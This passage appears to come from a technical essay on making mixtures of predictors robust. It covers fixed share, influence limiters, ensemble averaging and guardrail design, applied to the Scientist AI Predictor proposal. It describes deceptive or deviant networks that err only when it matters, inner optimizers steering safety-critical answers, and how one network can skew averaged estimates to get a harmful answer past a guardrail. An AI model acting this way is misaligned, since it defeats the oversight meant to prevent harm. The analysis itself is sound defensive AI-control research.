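How much accuracy the mixture loses depends on how many good members there are. A ceiling of 0.2 on each member's weight forces the mixture to rely on at least five members, so it can match the best group of five but not a single outstanding member. *Randomized Online PCA Algorithms with Regret Bounds* (Warmuth and Kuzmin, 2008) gives an algorithm that learns as well as the best subset of a given size, which is the right standard for such a mixture. Suppose one member gives every actual outcome a probability of 0.9 and the other nineteen give it 0.5. The capped mixture can then give the actual outcome at most 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58. Over 1,000 rounds it loses about 440 nats more than the best member, while Bayesian reweighting loses at most 3.0 nats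 more.

### Fixed share

*Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) addresses a different problem, in which the best member changes over time. Ordinary Bayesian reweighting adapts slowly, because a member that used to predict badly has to make up its whole deficit before it has much weight again. The paper's *fixed share* rule prevents this. In a common version, the rule takes a small fraction of each member's weight after every Bayesian update and divides the total equally among all the members.

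If the rule redistributes 1% of the weight each round among twenty members, no weight can fall below 0.0005 or rise above 0.9905. Although this maximum is high, the rule is very effective against a member with a tiny advantage. A deviant member that is better by 0.001 nats per round can increase its weight by at most about 0.1% in a round, while redistribution takes away 1% of its weight and gives back 0.0005. These effects balance at a weight of about 0.055, so the member never gets much above its starting weight.

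Fixed share is much less effective against a large or sudden advantage. The single unlikely word that raised the deviant member's weight from 0.05 to 0.98 under Bayesian reweighting would still raise it to about 0.97. If all the members then predict equally well, redistribution halves the weight's excess over 0.05 about every 69 rounds. A deviant member that can choose when to deviate would have nearly full control of the mixture if it acted soon after such an event.

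Fixed share also lets a member regain weight after an error. Under Bayesian reweighting, a member that assigns zero probability to something that then happens loses its weight permanently. Under fixed share, it immediately gets back a weight of 0.0005, and if it predicts as well as the others from then on, its weight returns to half its original value in about 69 rounds. However, the limit of 0.051 nats on the total loss a deviant member can add does not hold under fixed share.

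For an honest operator, fixed share with its fraction set to 1% can lose about 0.0095 nats per round, on top of the 3.0 nats that Bayesian reweighting can lose compared with the best member. In return, it can follow a change of best member, losing about 7.6 nats per change. The table compares the four rules, using the member with the tiny advantage to measure protection and the member that always predicts 0.9 to measure accuracy.

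| Rule | Weight of a deviant member that is 0.001 nats better per round, after 10,000 rounds | Extra loss compared with one outstanding member, after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform averaging | 0.05 | 549 nats |
| Bayesian reweighting | 0.999 | 3 nats |
| Bayesian reweighting with a ceiling of 0.2 | 0.2 | about 440 nats |
| Fixed share, 1% per round | 0.055 | about 12 nats |

Fixed share does well in both columns because it treats small and large advantages differently. If the outstanding member were the deviant, fixed share would give it a weight of about 0.98, while the ceiling would limit its weight to 0.2.

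### The influence limiter

Websites that recommend books or films face a similar problem, since a seller can create fake accounts to promote a product. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, summarize an algorithm that they introduced in 2007, the *influence limiter*. It works in four steps:

1. Process the ratings of an item one at a time, and record how far each rating moves the prediction for a particular user.
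2. When that user later rates the item, work out how much each earlier rating reduced or increased the prediction's error.
3. Add these amounts to each rater's running total, as credit if the error fell and as a debit if it rose.
4. Limit each rater's influence on the next item so that it can't do more harm than its accumulated credit plus a small starting allowance.

If the allowance is c/n, a rater can do at most c/n of net damage, and an attacker with n fake accounts can do at most c in total. Suppose the allowance is 0.01 and a rater has so far reduced the total error by 0.30. It can increase the error by at most 0.31, after which it has no influence until it earns more credit.

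The influence limiter gives members credit only for changing the prediction, so unlike Bayesian reweighting, it doesn't reward simple copying. A member that repeats the current prediction earns nothing. To earn credit, a copier would have to report before the member it copies. If all members answer at once, the operator would have to choose an order, and should choose one the members can't predict or influence.

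However, the influence limiter does not prevent serious damage to a single item. Resnick and Sami say they aim to limit net damage instead, because this lets informative raters gain influence over time. A patient deviant member can still build up influence on easy questions and use it all on one that matters, as it can under Bayesian reweighting. The algorithm also counts only the immediate effect of each rating, so a rater isn't penalized when a false rating misleads the system about later items. Resnick and Sami identify this as a problem for future work.

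This protection makes the system less accurate because it ignores some information from honest newcomers while they earn credit. The total information lost from each honest rater is at most proportional to log(n/c), however many items the person rates. Resnick and Sami prove that any method with the same protection must lose this much in the worst case, because it takes many ratings to tell an informed rater from one guessing at random. With c = 1, preparing for 10,000 fake accounts instead of 100 doubles the logarithm. If an attacker could create unlimited accounts, a system with this guarantee would have to ignore everyone's ratings.

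## What would either rule add to a neural network trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior?

Uniform averaging over several separately trained networks would limit the damage from one bad training run, as long as the runs don't all go wrong together. Reweighting the networks by how well they fit their training target would add much less protection, because a dangerous network can fit as well as a safe one. The Scientist AI proposal is a good test case because its target is a Bayesian mixture, but its developers would deploy a single network.

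### The Scientist AI Predictor

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI that explains and predicts events without pursuing goals. A world model generates causal theories that could explain the observed data, and an "inference machine" uses them to estimate the probability that a statement is true. One intended use is as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm.

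*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* extends the theory. It uses the name Predictor, or Q, for the network that answers questions. Its target, Pₙ, is the Bayesian posterior after n observations. Training minimizes an objective J, which is zero only if Q gives the same probability as Pₙ for every question.

Two features of the training are meant to keep Q from acquiring goals. The developers first rewrite most source material as records of who said what. For example, a web page claiming that the Earth is accelerating upward becomes a statement that the Flat Earth Society made this claim in 2025, and Q has to infer whether the claim is true. The paper specifies what this step must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. The training must also be *consequence-invariant*, which means it never rewards or selects a network for what happens when people use its predictions.

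A guardrail then checks each answer before the system releases it. Q estimates the probability of a specified harm both if the system releases the answer and if it withholds the answer. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a threshold α or more. (The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 adds about 2.3.) Q makes these estimates about its own answers, so the check is weaker if Q underestimates harm.

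### The bound on dangerous Predictors

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a Predictor is dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering at all. This definition concerns effects and not motives, so it covers an honest network with an unlucky pattern of errors as well as a deviant one. The paper's main theorem is

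probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The networks that random initialization could produce can be grouped by their loss J into narrow bands. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within any band.

After training, the dangerous share of every band is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the dangerous share of all the bands together can't be higher. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. If C_bad were a billion, the bound would be 1, which rules out nothing. According to the paper, neither quantity can be computed directly in practice.

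The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If one network in a hundred made each error, independently of the others, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper calls the one-in-a-hundred figure illustrative and notes that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

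An appendix makes a similar argument with geometry. Suppose networks' errors point in random directions in a space of 10,000 dimensions, and harm depends on 100 of those dimensions. On average, 1% of a network's squared error falls in those 100 dimensions. If a network needs 5% there to cause the harm, the appendix's formula puts the share of dangerous networks below 10⁻⁸⁹.

These numbers are tiny only if the errors arise separately. A network computes all its answers with the same parameters, so a single misconception, or a single goal, could produce all 10,000 errors at once. If one network in a million had such a flaw, R_shell would be at least 10⁻⁶, however many errors the harm required. According to the appendix, its estimate can fail if harmful errors lie in directions that many networks in a band share.

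C_bad may be small because consequence-invariant training has no direct signal favoring dangerous networks. Their share could increase only through an accidental link between danger and something that training does favor, such as capability or fit to the data. Such a link may exist, since Hubinger and colleagues describe how a search that selects only for accuracy could find a model with its own objective.

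### What the proposal leaves open

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* argues that an *inner optimizer*, a process in Q's weights that pursues its own goal, would either show up in Q's explanations or cause coordinated errors that J penalizes. But it concedes that Q might hold beliefs that never appear in words, and that an inner optimizer might give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. The only protection left would then be the claim that such networks are rare at every level of loss.

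The theorem also doesn't establish that Pₙ is safe. A perfectly trained Q would still need a guardrail that works over a whole deployment, which the paper lists as a separate assumption. If each of 100 answers raised the log-odds of harm by 0.05, all of them could pass a threshold of 0.1, but if their effects added up, they would raise the log-odds by 5 and multiply the odds by about 148.

Danger is defined by the risk that Pₙ assigns, so the definition misses any hazard that Pₙ underestimates. A malign hypothesis with substantial posterior weight could cause Pₙ to underestimate a hazard. Bengio and colleagues doubt that these hypotheses would gain much weight, because agentic instructions would make a theory longer and planning a takeover would use computation needed for accurate predictions. Xu's reply that simulated agents need no extra code to deceive applies here too. Bengio and colleagues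 say this threat needs more research.

*Safety from Honesty* adds that a posterior that gives significant weight to the presence of a malicious agent would also predict harm from it, so the guardrail would withhold more answers. This helps if the theory describes an agent and predicts what it will do to us, but not if the theory falsely predicts that the action is harmless.

Finally, the guarantee covers only one Predictor. The paper leaves to future work whether the guarantee extends to systems of interacting Predictors. It doesn't discuss averaging separately trained networks, so the calculations below go beyond the paper.

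### A mixture of theories and a single network

The posterior Pₙ is a Bayesian mixture of theories, so under the current weights, a malign theory with a posterior weight of 0.01 can change the probability of a single event by at most 0.01.

One setting of the parameters produces every answer, so the trained network is not a mixture in this sense. Bengio and colleagues describe their design as "a neural network (not a distribution over neural networks)", in contrast to earlier work on distributions over network weights. If training produces a network that deviates from Pₙ, no other networks dilute its answers, so it has a weight of 1.

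For example, suppose two theories have equal posterior weight, and one gives an action a 0.9 chance of causing harm while the other gives it zero. The posterior probability of harm is then 0.45. A deviant network can still output 0.001, because the 50% weight on the theory that predicts harm doesn't constrain the network's output. For the same reason, the limits on a Bayesian mixture's total loss apply to Pₙ, and to Q only as far as Q matches Pₙ. Bengio and colleagues say that in practice the trained network won't be the global optimum.

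A network can also lose a theory by accident. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for good theories to finding all the world's mountains by touch, with only an altimeter, and say there is no guarantee of finding them all. A theory that training misses has zero weight in Q's answers, whatever its weight in Pₙ.

*Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) describes an ensemble of networks as a mixture of delta functions, with all the weight on a few exact parameter settings. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that such an ensemble captures only the uncertainty from randomness in training. Averaging copies of Q would therefore not recreate the mixture of theories. If every copy matched Pₙ exactly, their average would also be Pₙ. Averaging can only reduce the networks' deviations from Pₙ.

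### Averaging twenty networks

Suppose each training run independently has a 0.01 chance of producing a dangerous network. Deploying one network then gives a 0.01 chance that a dangerous network controls every answer. Averaging twenty networks with equal weights gives the following chances.

| Dangerous networks out of twenty | Probability | Their combined weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.818 | 0 |
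| 1 | 0.165 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.10 |
| 3 or more | 0.001 | 0.15 or more |
| 11 or more | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.55 or more |

The chance that at least one network is dangerous rises from 0.01 to 0.18. The expected dangerous weight stays at 0.01, because each network contributes 0.05 × 0.01 to it. Averaging therefore makes some dangerous influence more likely, but a single dangerous network has only 0.05 of the weight instead of complete control, and a dangerous majority is practically impossible.

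This may not be an improvement, because a network with a weight of 0.05 can still reverse a decision near a threshold. But a single dangerous network can no longer mask a large risk.

Averaging also helps when training misses a theory by accident. Suppose a theory with a posterior weight of 0.2 predicts harm with certainty, and each training run has a 0.3 chance of missing it, which leaves that run's network reporting no risk from the theory. If the runs are independent, the chance that all twenty networks miss it is about 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹. If fourteen capture it, the average across all twenty puts the risk at 0.14.

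### Do separately trained networks fail independently?

The result about majorities depends on independence, which nobody has shown to hold for Predictors. All twenty networks would have the same data, objective and architecture, and a flaw in any of these could make them all dangerous. The theorem does not establish independence either, because it bounds the probability for each run but not how runs are related.

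The closest measurements concern ordinary mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied language models that judge which of two responses is better. In their main group of ten judges, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. They estimate how many independent judges would give the same information with the formula

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. For their ten judges, the answer is about 3.5.

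Two of the judges came from the same Qwen model and differed only in the random seed used in further training. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39. At a correlation of 0.37, twenty networks would be equivalent to about 2.5 independent ones. More accurate judges were no more independent. Three leading models from different companies were each right more than 90% of the time on one test, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

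These figures describe mistakes on individual questions, not the chance that a whole network is dangerous, and networks trained from scratch may have less in common than two versions of one model. They still give a sense of how much a moderate correlation could matter. In the table below, the middle column assumes a 0.0037 chance that a shared flaw makes all twenty networks dangerous. Without that flaw, each network is dangerous independently with probability 0.0063. Together, these assumptions keep each network's overall chance of being dangerous at 0.01 and give a correlation between networks of about 0.37.

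| | Independent runs | Correlation of 0.37 from a shared flaw | All runs fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one dangerous network | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Expected dangerous weight | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Dangerous majority | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.0037 | 0.01 |

With the shared flaw, averaging cuts the chance of dangerous control from 0.01 to 0.0037, a factor of less than three. Without any assumption about how the runs are related, the chance of a dangerous majority could be as high as 0.018, which would make averaging worse than deploying one network. That would happen if, whenever any networks failed, exactly eleven did.

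Agreement among the networks is weak evidence that they are safe. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, warns that highly correlated members disagree little even if their shared prediction is wrong. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty* says the main difficulty of deep ensembles is keeping the members different from one another, though random starting points and shuffled data are enough for some problems.

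Copying a network adds no protection. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a second instance of the Scientist AI could check whether releasing the first one's answer would cause harm. If both instances have the same parameters, the second would share any tendency of the first to underestimate harm. A separately trained second network would do better, but at a correlation of 0.37, the chance that both are dangerous is about 0.0038, compared with 0.0001 if they were independent.

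Separate runs are also useful for testing. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* suggests training from many random starting points and searching for dangerous networks within narrow bands of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none is weak evidence unless there are many runs. Even if the search never missed a dangerous network and the runs were independent, twenty runs without one would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a 14% chance that each run produces a dangerous network. Lowering that bound to 1% would take 299 such runs.

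### Averaging before or after the guardrail

The guardrail compares two probabilities that may both be small, and a network with a weight of 0.05 can make a small probability many times larger. Suppose that nineteen safe networks estimate a 2% chance of harm if the system releases an answer and a 0.1% chance if it withholds the answer. Releasing the answer raises the log-odds of harm by 3.0, so a guardrail with α = 1 withholds it.

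The dangerous network outputs a risk of 0% for releasing the answer and 100% for withholding it. The averages are then 1.9% and 5.1%, so releasing looks safer. Even an output of 13% for withholding would be enough to bring the rise in log-odds below 1, and the system would release the answer.

An operator can prevent this by running the guardrail separately on each network's estimates and combining the results. If the system withholds an answer whenever the guardrail rejects it for at least half of the networks, one dangerous network changes nothing in this example. A stricter rule, much like the most cautious form of consensus sampling, would withhold an answer if the guardrail rejected it for any network. A harmful answer would then get through only if it passed the guardrail on all twenty networks' estimates, but any one network could block every answer.

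### Networks with equal loss

Bayesian reweighting would replace the equal weights with weights based on each network's loss. This would reduce the influence of networks that predict poorly overall, but how dangerous a network is depends on where its errors fall. In a simple example, the loss is the total squared difference from Pₙ over 10,000 questions.

| Network | Errors | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
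| A | Off by 0.05 on every question | 25 |
| B | Off by 0.5 on 100 unrelated questions | 25 |
| C | Underestimates harm by 0.5 on 100 questions that the guardrail relies on | 25 |
| D | Underestimates harm by 0.5 on 50 such questions | 12.5 |

A, B and C have the same loss, so reweighting keeps their weights equal if they started equal. Only C has the kind of errors that could let a harmful plan past the guardrail. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* groups networks like these three into the same loss band. It claims that networks like C make up a tiny share of a band, not that their loss identifies them.

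If D's errors are enough to cause harm, reweighting is worse than averaging. If the total loss is treated as log loss, D's lead of 12.5 would multiply its odds against each of the others by about 268,000. In a mixture of D and nineteen networks like A, D would end up with more than 99.99% of the weight.

Some evidence suggests that networks trained the same way can differ greatly in a property related to safety. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often one could prove that small changes to an input wouldn't change a network's answer. Across ten random seeds, the gap between the best and worst networks was 83%. The paper contrasts this with an earlier study of image classifiers, in which accuracy varied by only 0.5% across fifty seeds. The two studies used different networks, so the comparison doesn't show that networks with equal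 loss vary this much in robustness.

A loss that gives more weight to questions about harm would separate the networks better, and the paper requires training to give such questions at least a fixed share of the weight. If the 100 questions on which C errs carried half of the total weight, C's average loss would be 0.125, fifty times A's. But if those 100 were among a million questions about harm that together carried half of the weight, C's errors would add only about 0.00001 to its average loss, far less than A's 0.0025. The operator would therefore need to know roughly which questions a dangerous network would get wrong.

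### Reweighting after deployment

An operator could instead reweight the networks by how well they predict events after deployment. But a dangerous network that errs only when it matters would keep its weight until then, as a malign hypothesis does. This reweighting also conflicts with the design of the Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* rules out choosing among versions of a network by their errors after deployment, because this would favor networks that steer events. For example, a network that forecasts a bank run may help to cause one, and would then gain weight for being right.

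Equal fixed weights don't create this incentive, since nothing that happens after deployment can change them. The paper still allows developers to add later observations to the dataset for a new training run, so an operator who averages twenty networks could use the new evidence by retraining all twenty and weighting them equally.
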